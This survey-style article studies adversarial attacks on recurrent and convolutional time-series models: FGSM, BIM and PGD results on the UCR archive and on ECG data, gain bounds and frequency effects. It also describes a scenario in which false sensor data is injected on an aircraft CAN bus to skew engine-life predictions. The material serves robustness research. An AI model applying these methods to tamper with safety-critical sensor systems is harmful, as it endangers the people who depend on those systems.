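# Adversarial Robustness of Recurrent and Convolutional Models on Time-Series and Sensor Data

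## The two kinds of model, sensor data and the attacker

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a trained model keeps producing correct outputs when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Researchers first saw models fail this way in image recognition, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network choose the wrong label. Networks that process measurements over time, such as engine temperatures, heart signals or household power use, have the same weakness. Engineers have long chosen between two designs for such data. A recurrent network processes a series one step at a time and carries an internal state forward, while a convolutional network slides short filters along the time axis and combines their outputs in layers. Engineers often use them for the same jobs, so it would be useful to know whether one is easier to mislead than the other.

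*GENADA* (2026), which proposes an efficient way to generate attacks on time-series classifiers, lists Transformers and state-space models among the current alternatives to recurrent and convolutional networks, and notes that no family performs best on every dataset. The newer families have been tested less against attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) is by its own account one of the first studies of how state-space forecasters behave under attack. Convolutional networks remain in use. One helps align crystal collimators at CERN's Large Hadron Collider by classifying a series of beam-loss readings, and *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) examines how well it withstands attack.

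### Sensor windows and the three tasks

Several sensors on one machine, each recording a number at regular intervals, produce a multivariate time series. A model usually takes a fixed-length window of this series as input. With T time steps and N sensors, the window X is an array with T rows and N columns, where row xₜ holds the N readings taken at time t.

In *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, Mode and Hoque (2020) used windows of this kind from C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of turbofan engines. Seven of its 21 sensors never change, leaving 14. Their recurrent networks took 80 time cycles at once, so each input was an 80-by-14 array of 1,120 numbers. Their convolutional network took 100 cycles, or 1,400 numbers, so the window length varied with the architecture. They also rescaled the raw readings to a common range. Rescaling of some kind is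 standard, because a change of 0.1 means little until one knows whether it is in degrees, bars or standard deviations.

Ismail Fawaz (2020), in *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification*, distinguishes the main tasks for these models. In classification, the model assigns one label to the whole window, such as "fault" or "no fault". In forecasting, it predicts future values of the series from past ones. In anomaly detection, it determines whether an observation is normal. The task in the turbofan study, estimating how long a machine will last before it fails, resembles forecasting because its output is a real number, not a label.

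Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss J, a number that measures how wrong the output is. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. For forecasting, it is often the squared error. The attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the same loss.

### Convolutional networks

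The basic element of a one-dimensional convolutional network (1D-CNN) is the filter, a small array of k rows and N columns of weights. The network places the filter on k consecutive time steps, multiplies each reading by the weight that lies on it, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies a simple nonlinear function. It then moves the filter one step along and repeats the calculation:

aₜ = ReLU(b + Σⱼ Σₙ wⱼₙ xₜ₊ⱼ,ₙ), with j running from 0 to k − 1 and n from 1 to N.

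ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For a single sensor, Ismail Fawaz gives the example of a filter with weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which turns the series into its three-step moving average. A filter such as (2, 0, −1) responds to particular differences between nearby readings. Training sets the weights, and the same weights apply at every position, so a filter responds to a given pattern wherever it occurs in the window.

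A layer contains many filters, often 64 or 128. Each produces a new series, and together these series form a multivariate input for the next layer. Local pooling shortens each series by replacing short stretches with their average or maximum, and global average pooling reduces each series to its mean over the whole window. A last layer converts these means into class probabilities or a forecast.

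The receptive field is the stretch of input that can affect one output value. If the filters move one step at a time, each layer with filters of length k adds k − 1 steps to it. *WaveNet* (2016), which introduced a convolutional model for generating audio, gives an example in which four layers of length-2 filters cover only five time steps. It widens the receptive field with dilation, in which the filter skips readings at regular intervals. *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling* (2018) also uses dilation, for general sequence tasks. A layer whose filter reads inputs spaced d steps apart adds (k − 1)d steps. Three layers with k = 3 and spacings of 1, 2 and 4 therefore cover 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 steps, compared with seven without dilation. Doubling the spacing at each layer makes the receptive field grow exponentially with depth. Both works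 use causal convolutions, in which an output depends only on present and past readings. Classifiers that receive a complete window do not need this restriction.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network has no filter of fixed length. At each time step it combines the current readings with a vector h, the hidden state, which it computed one step earlier. In the simplest form,

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b),

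where W and U are matrices of weights, b is a vector of constants, and tanh squeezes every value into the range between −1 and 1. After the last step the network can compute its answer from the final state alone. A reading from the start of the window influences that answer only through the chain of states in between.

Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences because the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights, tends to shrink towards zero as it passes back through many steps. Ismail Fawaz gives this as one reason why researchers rarely used recurrent networks for time-series classification, as opposed to forecasting. The others are that these networks are designed to produce an output at every time step and that their calculations are hard to run in parallel. Their rarity helps explain why early attacks on time-series classifiers mostly targeted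 convolutional models.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) eases the training problem with a second vector, the cell state c, and with gates that control what enters and leaves it. *Simplified Gating in Long Short-term Memory (LSTM) Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) sets out the standard version, which in the present notation is:

fₜ = σ(Wᶠxₜ + Uᶠhₜ₋₁ + bᶠ) (forget gate)

iₜ = σ(Wⁱxₜ + Uⁱhₜ₋₁ + bⁱ) (input gate)

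oₜ = σ(Wᵒxₜ + Uᵒhₜ₋₁ + bᵒ) (output gate)

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ tanh(Wᶜxₜ + Uᶜhₜ₋₁ + bᶜ) (cell state)

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) (hidden state)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The network keeps the old cell state almost unchanged where the forget gate is close to 1 and erases it where the gate is close to 0. The input gate scales the new content, and the output gate sets how much of the cell state reaches the hidden state. Every entry of hₜ therefore lies between −1 and 1, while cₜ can accumulate over many steps and has no such limit. The gates depend on the current readings, so a changed reading can alter both what the memory contains and how much of it the network keeps.

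The first LSTMs had no forget gate; a later paper added it so that the network could reset its own state. *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) recounts this history and compares the standard LSTM with eight variants on speech, handwriting and music, in 5,400 training runs. Its standard LSTM also had "peephole" connections from the cell to the gates, which the equations above leave out. None of the variants was significantly better, and the most critical parts were the forget gate and the tanh applied to the cell state at the output. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simplified relative that merges the forget and input gates into one update gate. Its other gate, the reset gate, controls how much of the previous state is used to compute new content.

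Recurrent and convolutional layers of similar width can differ several times over in size. An LSTM layer with H cells and N inputs has 4(H² + HN + H) parameters, which is 46,000 for 100 cells and 14 sensors. A convolutional layer with 64 filters of length 8 on the same sensors has 64 × (8 × 14 + 1) = 7,232. Neither number depends on the window length, because both networks reuse their weights at every time step. A comparison that swaps one type of layer for the other therefore usually changes the model's capacity too.

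### Adversarial perturbations and random noise

Let f be the trained model, X a window and y its correct label or value. An adversarial perturbation is an array δ, of the same shape as X, that the attacker adds to the window in order to raise the loss while keeping the change small:

maximise J(f(X + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

*GENADA* describes the attacker's general aim in these terms. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the change δ, as measured by the norm ‖δ‖. The L∞ norm is the largest single change anywhere in the window, so an L∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker move every reading of every sensor by up to 0.1. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 budget limits their combined size.

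Two models with different window lengths face attackers of different total strength, measured in L2, even if both experiments report the same L∞ budget ε. An attacker who moves all T × N readings by exactly ε produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of ε√(TN). At ε = 0.1, that is about 0.5 for a single series of 24 readings, 2.2 for one of 500, and 3.3 for the 80-by-14 turbofan window.

An attack can also be defined as a search for the smallest δ that changes the model's output. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) define it this way in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, and Mode and Hoque apply the same definition to remaining-life prediction. The definition fits classification better, because a label either changes or stays the same. A predicted lifetime shifts slightly under almost any change of input, so requiring only that it differ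 is hardly a constraint. For forecasts, the informative measure is how large an error the attacker can cause within a given budget.

A model that copes with ordinary sensor noise may still fail under an adversarial perturbation of the same size, because an attacker can choose the direction that affects the model most. Suppose a model decides by a weighted sum of its d = TN inputs, with weight vector w. The most effective direction is then w, so an attacker with an L2 budget points the whole perturbation along it. A random perturbation of equal length spreads over all d directions, and only about 1/√d of its length falls along w. It must typically be about √d times as long as the attacker's to change the decision. For the turbofan window, where d = 1,120, that is roughly 33 times as long.

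Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the same √d relation holds, up to constants, for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between the classes does not curve too sharply near the input. In an earlier numerical example from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs was at least 15 times more robust to random noise than to adversarial noise.

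Fawzi and colleagues also studied an intermediate case, similar to an attacker controlling only part of the input. If the attacker can choose the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace, it must be about √(d/m) times the worst-case minimum. An attacker who controls one per cent of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum. For an attacker who controls one of the 14 turbofan sensors, the formula would give √14, or about 3.7. This is only a rough guide, because one sensor's readings are not a random subspace and the model may rely on that sensor heavily or hardly at all.

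Random noise can still do harm. Mode and Hoque report that, in earlier work, even a very small amount of random sensor noise could badly distort estimates of remaining life. But the theory implies that a test with random noise is a poor guide to the worst case, and that the gap between random and worst-case effects tends to widen as windows get longer.

### What the attacker knows and where the change enters

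The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes attacks by the stage at which they occur. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the data on which a trained model makes predictions. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. The perturbation δ defined above is the change made in an evasion attack.

NIST also classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. NIST justifies this very strong assumption mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to send it inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and may, for example, know the architecture but not the weights.

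Papers on time series do not always define black-box and gray-box attackers the same way. *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (Karim, Majumdar and Darabi, 2019) at first defines a black-box attacker as one who knows the target's architecture and training procedure, which NIST's scheme would call a gray-box attacker. The paper's experiments were stricter, giving the black-box attacker only predicted labels and no access to the model's internals or training data. The attacker used those labels to train a substitute network that imitated the target, then trained a second network to generate perturbations against the substitute. An attack computed on one model and applied to another is called a transfer attack, and is the natural option for anyone who cannot obtain the target's weights.

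An attacker who knows the model still needs a way to change its input. Mode and Hoque describe a typical monitoring system in which sensors on a machine send their readings over a network to a nearby computer. That computer runs the trained model, while a cloud service retrains it on new data. An attacker could compromise the sensors or the network link and replace true readings with altered ones. Mode and Hoque consider the cloud less exposed because commercial providers protect it. An attacker could also alter stored data. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues mention medical records altered to obtain a reimbursement and food spectra altered to hide a cheap ingredient. If altered records later enter a training set, the tampering is also a poisoning attack.

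The turbofan study's attack scenario is set on an aircraft, where electronic units exchange messages over a shared line, the controller area network (CAN) bus. CISA's *CAN Bus Network Implementation in Avionics*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, warned that a person with unsupervised physical access to an aircraft could attach a device to this bus and inject false data. The readings at risk included engine telemetry, altitude, airspeed and angle of attack, and a pilot relying on the instruments could not have told false values from true ones. Mode and Hoque apply this to predictive maintenance. Their attacker records the engine data from the bus, computes a perturbation for the window, and sends the altered readings to the model that estimates the engine's remaining life. An estimate that is too low leads to unnecessary maintenance and lost flying time, while one that is too high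 delays maintenance and may end in engine failure.

The attacker's access to the data is plausible in this scenario, but their knowledge of the model is less so. A device on the bus can change readings, but it does not reveal the model's weights, which a white-box attack needs. The attacker would have to steal a copy of the model or use an attack that transfers from another model. An attacker who alters live data must also choose the early changes in a window before the later readings exist. White-box results on complete, recorded windows are therefore best read as estimates of how bad an attack could be. They are useful for comparing architectures because the attacker has the same advantages against each model.

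### The first large test on time series

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues were the first to study attacks on the whole UCR archive, a public collection that then held 85 datasets of single-variable series. They attacked a ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcut connections that carry a block's input past its layers. It had three blocks of three convolutional layers, with filters of length 8, 5 and 3 in each block, followed by global average pooling. By the arithmetic above, each value before pooling depends on at most 40 consecutive readings, but the pooling averages over the entire series.

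They attacked with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small ones. Both had an L∞ budget of 0.1. The paper gives the drops in accuracy as percentages but doesn't state whether these are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy.

| Data | Task | Fall under FGSM | Fall under BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 85 datasets, average | Various | 43.2% | 56.89% |
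| Beef | Pure or adulterated meat, from spectra | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| FordA | Engine symptom present or absent, from 500 noise readings | 57.9% | 70.2% |
| SmallKitchenAppliances | Kettle, microwave or toaster, from a day of power use | 38.4% | 57% |

For two other datasets, the paper gives accuracy both before and after the attack. On Coffee, which separates Arabica from Robusta beans, FGSM lowered accuracy from 100% to 50%. On Ham, which separates Spanish from French cured ham, BIM lowered it from 80% to 21%. Guessing would get about half of a two-class problem right, and accuracy on Ham fell well below that because the attack moved most windows across the boundary into the wrong class.

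Half of the archive's simulated datasets were among the six hardest to attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest this may be because people designed the classes to differ in ways that small changes cannot hide. Short series were also harder to attack. ItalyPowerDemand, with only 24 readings per series, was the second hardest dataset, and attacks on it needed a budget of 0.3 or more. They explain this by the smaller total change that an attacker can make to a short series, which agrees with the √(TN) growth of the L2 norm. DiatomSizeReduction was an exception for a different reason. The network had overfitted its tiny training set and was right only 30% of the time before any attack, so it had little accuracy to lose.

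These results established that convolutional time-series classifiers are vulnerable, but the researchers did not test recurrent networks. They applied the altered series to a second network, whose accuracy fell by 38.2% for FGSM and 42.8% for BIM, but that network was also convolutional. Karim and colleagues, who found successful attacks on all 42 UCR datasets they tried, targeted a convolutional network, a fully connected one and a classical nearest-neighbour method. A fall of 57% on a ResNet might reflect something about convolution, or any accurate model might suffer it under the same attack. Finding out whether architecture matters requires attacking a recurrent and a convolutional network at the same ε. The two networks must also perform about equally well on clean data, since a poor model can look robust because its accuracy has little room to fall.

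## How a small perturbation passes through a convolutional network

Apart from its nonlinear functions, a convolutional network only multiplies and adds, so one line of algebra gives the effect of a perturbation on a single filter. It also shows why some filters react to a steady offset and others to rapid jitter. A common explanation of why convolutional models are fragile relies on this difference.

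### The gain of one filter

Take a filter with weights w₀ to wₖ₋₁ on a single sensor. Adding δ to the readings changes its output at time t, before the ReLU, by

Δaₜ = Σⱼ wⱼ δₜ₊ⱼ.

Under an L∞ budget no entry of δ exceeds ε in size, so

|Δaₜ| ≤ ε Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

An attacker who can change each input value by at most ε changes a filter's output the most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. The output then changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so this sum is the filter's gain, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. With several sensors, the sum includes the weights for all of them, so a filter of length 8 on the 14 turbofan sensors has 112 absolute weights to sum.

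The filter (0.5, −1, 0.5) computes how far a reading lies below the average of its two neighbours. Its gain is 2, which an attacker reaches by raising both neighbours by ε and lowering the reading between them by ε. A constant offset has no effect because it moves all three readings equally. The moving average (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) has a gain of 1. It passes a constant offset in full but largely cancels a perturbation that alternates in sign.

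| Filter | Gain | Output change under a constant offset of ε | Output change under an alternating ±ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −1, 0.5) | 2 | 0 | 2ε, alternating in sign |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1 | ε | ε/3, alternating in sign |

Alternation at every step is the fastest oscillation a sampled series can contain. For a slower wave that repeats every 20 readings, the first filter passes about 5% of the amplitude and the moving average passes about 97%.

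How easy a model is to fool depends on how large the attacker's effect is compared with the model's response to real differences between the classes, not on gain alone. Multiplying all the weights of a filter by ten raises both its gain and its response to those differences tenfold. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can erase or forge a ripple of amplitude 0.05 that distinguishes two classes, but can do little if the classes differ by a level shift of 1.

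### From one layer to the whole network

A layer's gain under an L∞ budget is the largest gain among its filters. If the first layer changes no value by more than G₁ε, the second changes none by more than G₂G₁ε, and so on. Since ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1, it never enlarges a difference, and the whole stack obeys

largest output change ≤ G₁ × G₂ × … × G_L × ε.

Multiplying the perturbation size ε by the gain of every layer always gives a valid bound on the output change, but the bound is usually too loose to be useful. For nine layers with a gain of 2 each, the gains multiply to 512, so at ε = 0.1 the bound is about 51. Shortcut connections do not tighten it, because a block that adds its input to the output of its layers can have a gain as high as 1 plus the gain of those layers.

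The bound is loose because the perturbation that one layer amplifies most is rarely the one that passes best through the next. Suppose the moving average follows the filter (0.5, −1, 0.5), with no ReLU between them. The product of their gains is 2, but the true gain of the pair is only 2/3, because the first filter responds most to an alternating perturbation and the average cuts alternation to a third. A ReLU between them can undo part of this cancellation. If the three values entering the average change by +2ε, −2ε and +2ε, and the ReLU has switched off the middle one, the average moves by 4ε/3 instead of 2ε/3. The ReLU doesn't amplify the perturbation itself, but it can let more of it through the next layer, by an amount that depends on the window under attack.

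A tighter bound has to account for the direction in which each layer amplifies a perturbation as well as the amount. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2022) describes the product of the layers' L2 gains as the trivial bound. It instead solves an optimisation problem that links the layers through matrices recording each layer's worst-case gain and the direction in which it occurs. On six small networks of different widths, this method gave clearly tighter bounds than the product, and its result holds for windows of any length. *LipKernel* (2024) applies similar reasoning to network design, constraining the layers jointly because separate limits ignore how they interact. Even these methods give only upper bounds. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard (*Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley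 transform*, 2023), so no efficient general method is known. The constant also covers every possible input, whereas an attacker starts from one window, where the network may be much less sensitive.

Batch normalisation, which the ResNet of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues applies after every convolutional layer, changes each filter's gain, so the sensitivity of two networks can't be compared from their convolution weights alone. After training, it replaces each value a by γ(a − μ)/√(σ² + c) + β, where μ and σ are a fixed mean and standard deviation from the training data, γ and β are learned, and c is a tiny constant. This multiplies the filter's gain by |γ|/√(σ² + c). A filter whose output varied little in training, with σ = 0.1 and γ = 1, becomes ten times as sensitive.

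The CERN classifier in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* normalises each window by its own mean and standard deviation before the first layer, partly as protection against shifts of the mean. This removes a constant offset over the whole window, which is the worst perturbation for a moving-average filter, but it does not remove an offset over half the window.

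How much pooling shrinks a perturbation depends heavily on the norm. Pauli and colleagues show that averaging ℓ values has an L2 gain of 1/√ℓ, while taking their maximum has a gain of 1 when the pooled stretches do not overlap. Global average pooling over 500 positions therefore has an L2 gain of about 0.045. Averaging dilutes a change confined to a few readings, but its gain under an L∞ budget is 1, because an attacker who raises all 500 values equally raises their mean by the same amount.

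### Local reach and repeated patterns

A perturbed reading can affect only the outputs whose receptive fields contain it. The ResNet described earlier has a receptive field of 40 readings, so one altered reading affects at most 40 positions in each final feature series. In a window of 500 readings, that is 8% of the values in the global average. If each of those values changes by at most some amount, the average changes by at most 8% of that amount. In a recurrent network, the same reading can in principle influence every later state. Other things being equal, this kind of convolutional network should therefore be harder to attack for someone who controls only a handful of readings.

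An attacker who can change every reading does not have that disadvantage, and shared weights make the attack simpler because one repeated pattern works at every position. For example, a network might apply the filter (0.5, −1, 0.5) with b = 0 to a flat series, followed by a ReLU and a global average. An alternating perturbation of size ε makes the filter's output alternate between 2ε and −2ε, which averages to zero. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which raises the average to ε. Together, the three components measure how much rapid oscillation the window contains, wherever it occurs, so an attacker can raise that measurement with a faint ripple across the whole window without knowing where the real events are.

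A repeatable pattern gives a white-box attacker little advantage, since the gradient already supplies a separate change for each reading. It matters more to an attacker who cannot control the timing. For this reason, *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021), which concerns attacks on electrocardiogram (ECG) monitors, requires its perturbations to work on any heartbeat.

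### Does high-frequency detail make convolutional networks fragile?

The usual explanation starts with the filter's short length. A filter that spans three consecutive readings can detect a sharp kink but can hardly distinguish a wave that repeats every 200 readings from one that repeats every 300. Mathematically, a filter confined to a short stretch of time must respond to a broad range of frequencies. A network built from such filters might therefore learn to rely on fine, rapid detail, which small perturbations can easily imitate.

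The main evidence comes from images. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Perturbations against networks with short shared filters contained more high-frequency energy than those against fully connected networks or networks with image-wide filters. They also contained more than those against networks with short unshared filters, so locality alone was not the cause. The researchers then added a faint class-specific signal at high frequencies to both training and test images. A linear network with three hidden layers of short shared filters reached 98.5% accuracy using this signal. The unshared version reached 54.7%, and the fully connected and image-wide versions stayed near 41%, about what such models achieve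 without the signal.

These experiments support the first half of the explanation, that short shared filters favour rapid detail, at least where the data contain it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little useful high-frequency content, the effect disappeared. The experiments give less support to the second half, that this preference causes the fragility. The attack succeeded on between 99.7% and 100% of images for every design, including Transformers with hardly any convolution. These rates are too close to 100% to rank the designs, but they show that removing the high-frequency bias did not make a network safe. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) offers some indirect support for the explanation, since it finds that image networks rely mainly on low frequencies after adversarial training, while ordinarily trained ones use both low and high frequencies.

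### Smooth and rapid attacks on heart and brain signals

Heart recordings allow a more direct test of whether a network can still be fooled when the attacker cannot use rapid oscillation. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that classifies single-lead ECGs as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms or noise. They wanted realistic perturbations, because ordinary gradient attacks left square-edged steps that no heart would produce. They therefore averaged each perturbation over neighbouring readings with five bell-shaped kernels, from 5 to 19 readings long, and optimised it through that smoothing.

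The kernels reduce an alternating ±ε pattern to about 4% of its size. A 20 Hz wave, which repeats every 15 readings at the dataset's 300 readings per second, keeps about 40%, and slower waves keep more. Even so, the smoothed attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the recordings that the network had classified correctly. Two clinicians judged that, on average, 246.5 of 250 altered recordings still belonged to the same class as their originals. They correctly told altered recordings from originals 62% of the time for the smoothed attack and 95% for the ordinary one.

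Han and colleagues did not report how often the ordinary attack succeeded at the same budget. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024) makes that comparison for groups of three convolutional networks that average their predictions. The ordinary attack there was PGD, which takes repeated gradient steps within the L∞ budget.

| Recordings | ε | Accuracy before attack | Under PGD | Under smoothed attack |
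|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lead | 10 | 83.8% | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| One lead | 50 | 83.8% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Twelve leads | 0.025 | 80.3% | 33.0% | 29.1% |
| Twelve leads | 0.05 | 80.3% | 13.5% | 7.5% |

The two datasets use different signal scales, so their budgets are not comparable. Within each row, smoothing weakened the attack by about two percentage points at most, and on the twelve-lead data the smoothed attack was stronger. Smoothed perturbations also satisfy the L∞ budget, so an ideal unrestricted attack would be at least as strong as a smoothed one. The 20-step PGD attack evidently failed to find stronger perturbations that were smooth.

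Wiedeman and Wang also gave two of the three networks different parts of the frequency range, hoping the networks would not share weaknesses. On the single-lead data at ε = 10, this lowered accuracy under PGD from 66.8% to 59.0%, although it improved the group's uncertainty estimates. If the weakness lay in one band, separating the bands should have left some of the networks able to resist the attack.

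Attacks restricted to high frequencies also succeed against these models. In *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) removed the slow components from each attack step, keeping only waves that repeat at least once every eight readings or so, then rescaled the step to its original L2 size. Against InceptionTime, a group of convolutional networks, the attack succeeded on 82.60% of ECG series with the filter and 82.46% without it. By their measure, the low-frequency part made up about 3% of the squared size of the filtered perturbation and 13% of the unfiltered one. The unfiltered attack thus used mostly faster components, as the high-frequency explanation predicts, but the smoothed attacks show that an attack can succeed without a free choice of frequencies.

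ECG networks are therefore vulnerable to both slow and fast perturbations, so dependence on rapid detail is not the main reason they fail. A more likely explanation is that a network is vulnerable at whatever frequencies it uses to separate the classes, which in heart signals include fairly slow ones. None of these studies ran the same frequency-limited attacks on a recurrent network, so they cannot show that convolutional networks are more vulnerable in this respect.

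Evidence from electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of electrical activity in the brain, is more limited. *RobustSeiz* (2026) attacked EEGNet, a compact convolutional network, with one FGSM step of ε = 0.05 on normalised data. The predicted probability of a seizure rose from 0.05 to 0.89 in one background window and fell from 0.90 to 0.12 in one window recorded during a seizure. The perturbation could use any frequency, so the result shows that the network is fragile but not which frequencies it is sensitive to. *Time-Frequency Jointed Imperceptible Adversarial Attack to Brainprint Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2024) builds perturbations from separate frequency bands to attack models that identify people from their EEG, but it does so mainly to make the perturbations harder to see. *Tiny noise, big mistakes* attacked a speller that recognises a character by the frequency at which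 it flickers. A faint periodic perturbation, acting on the frequencies the speller uses to tell characters apart, made it mistake a character at 8.6 Hz for one at 13.2 Hz.

The measuring equipment also limits which perturbations an attacker can use. Heart monitors filter out frequencies outside a certain range before classification, so *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* confines its perturbations to that range. A high-frequency perturbation that fools a network on stored data may be filtered out by a real monitor before it reaches the network.

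### Filter length and depth

Testing longer filters is one way to check whether short ones are the main problem. Ortega Caro and colleagues found that longer filters reduced the high-frequency bias in images and that extra depth increased it, but neither result measures robustness. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) measured robustness for all 64 combinations of four filter sizes, from 3×3 to 9×9, across the three stages of an image network. Larger filters did not generally improve it. They began to help noticeably on images enlarged to 128×128, but robustness on enlarged images was consistently worse than on small ones, and the paper still recommends 3×3 filters.

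There seems to be no comparable experiment on time series that varies filter length or depth, or measures the filters' frequency response, while holding the rest of the network fixed. The image results transfer only loosely, because a sensor window may hold hundreds of readings along a single axis and its sampling rate determines which changes count as rapid. A fair test would also have to separate the effect of filter length from that of receptive field, for instance by comparing one long filter with a stack of short ones that covers the same readings.

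## How a small perturbation passes through a recurrent network

In a recurrent network, a perturbed reading changes the hidden state, and each later step shrinks or enlarges that change as it passes it on. The final size of the change depends on the weights that carry the state forward and, in an LSTM, on the gates.

### A state of one number

Take a recurrent network with one sensor, no nonlinear function and a state h that is a single number, starting at zero:

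hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + 0.1·xₜ.

Suppose an attacker adds ε to each of 50 readings. The last reading shifts the final state by 0.1ε, the one before it by 0.1aε, the one before that by 0.1a²ε, and so on. The total is a geometric series:

Δh₅₀ = 0.1ε(1 + a + a² + … + a⁴⁹) = 0.1ε(1 − a⁵⁰)/(1 − a).

| Perturbation | Shift in final state, a = 0.9 | Shift in final state, a = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| ε on all 50 readings | 0.995ε | 8.46ε |
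| ε on all 100 readings of a longer window | 1.00ε | 31.2ε |
| ε on the last reading only | 0.1ε | 0.1ε |
| ε on one reading, 20 steps before the end | 0.012ε | 0.149ε |
| Random +ε or −ε on each of 50 readings (standard deviation) | 0.23ε | 1.24ε |

With a = 0.9, old changes fade, and the total shift cannot exceed ε however long the window is. An attacker who controls only a few readings therefore has the most effect by changing the latest ones. With a = 1.02, the oldest readings have the most influence, and the total shift grows without limit as the window lengthens.

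As with filters, a shift in the network's final state matters only relative to the shift that real differences between the classes produce. Suppose two classes differ by an amount s in the last five readings only. This difference moves the final state by 0.41s when a = 0.9 and by 0.52s when a = 1.02. An attacker who can change all 50 readings can cancel it by shifting each one by 0.41s in the first network but only 0.06s in the second. Long memory makes a network easier to attack when the useful evidence is recent, because changes to many earlier readings also affect the final state.

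### The same calculation as a convolution

The final state in this example is a weighted sum of the readings, with weights 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, counting back from the end. That is exactly what a convolutional filter computes, except that this filter is as long as the window. Any linear recurrence can be rewritten this way. If the state is a vector, with hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ and output yₜ = C hₜ, then substituting each step into the next gives

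yₜ = CB xₜ + CAB xₜ₋₁ + CA²B xₜ₋₂ + …

S4 is a state-space model whose linear recurrence can run as one long convolution. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the convolution's filter weight for a reading k steps back as CAᵏB.

The filter gain from the previous section therefore also applies to linear recurrences. For a = 0.9, the absolute weights add up to 0.995, which matches the shift found above. Because all the weights are positive, the most damaging perturbation is a constant offset. A perturbation that alternates between +ε and −ε moves the final state by only about 0.05ε. This recurrence responds to frequency much like a moving average. Other choices of A can make the weights oscillate, in which case the most damaging perturbation oscillates with them.

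Recurrent and convolutional models overlap but are not the same. In the recurrent example, two numbers determine all 50 weights, so the weights can only shrink or grow at a constant rate. A convolutional layer's weights can each take any value, but inputs beyond the filter's length have no effect on its output. The LSTM is not linear, but for a small perturbation of a particular window it still acts approximately like a long filter whose weights depend on the window.

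### Larger states and longer windows

In a nonlinear network the multiplier a becomes a matrix that changes at every step. This matrix, the Jacobian Jₛ, gives the change in each entry of hₛ per unit of change in each entry of hₛ₋₁. Let Bₜ be the matrix that gives the direct effect of the reading xₜ on hₜ. After n steps, a small perturbation δ has shifted the final state by approximately

Δhₙ ≈ Σₜ Jₙ Jₙ₋₁ ⋯ Jₜ₊₁ Bₜ δₜ.

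For the simple tanh network, Jₛ is the recurrent weight matrix U with each row multiplied by 1 − h², where h is the new value of that row's unit. This factor is close to 1 when h is near zero but only 0.19 when h is 0.9, so units near −1 or 1 pass on little of a small change. The gradients that shrink during training contain the same products of these matrices, so the same shrinkage can also hinder a gradient attack.

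If J were the same at every step, its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, would take the place of |a|. If the spectral radius is below 1, every change eventually dies out, but it may grow a great deal first. The matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9) has a spectral radius of 0.9, yet a change of 1 in the second entry of the state produces a change of about 19 in the first entry nine steps later. Such a network is stable in the long run but still very sensitive if the window ends while the change is large.

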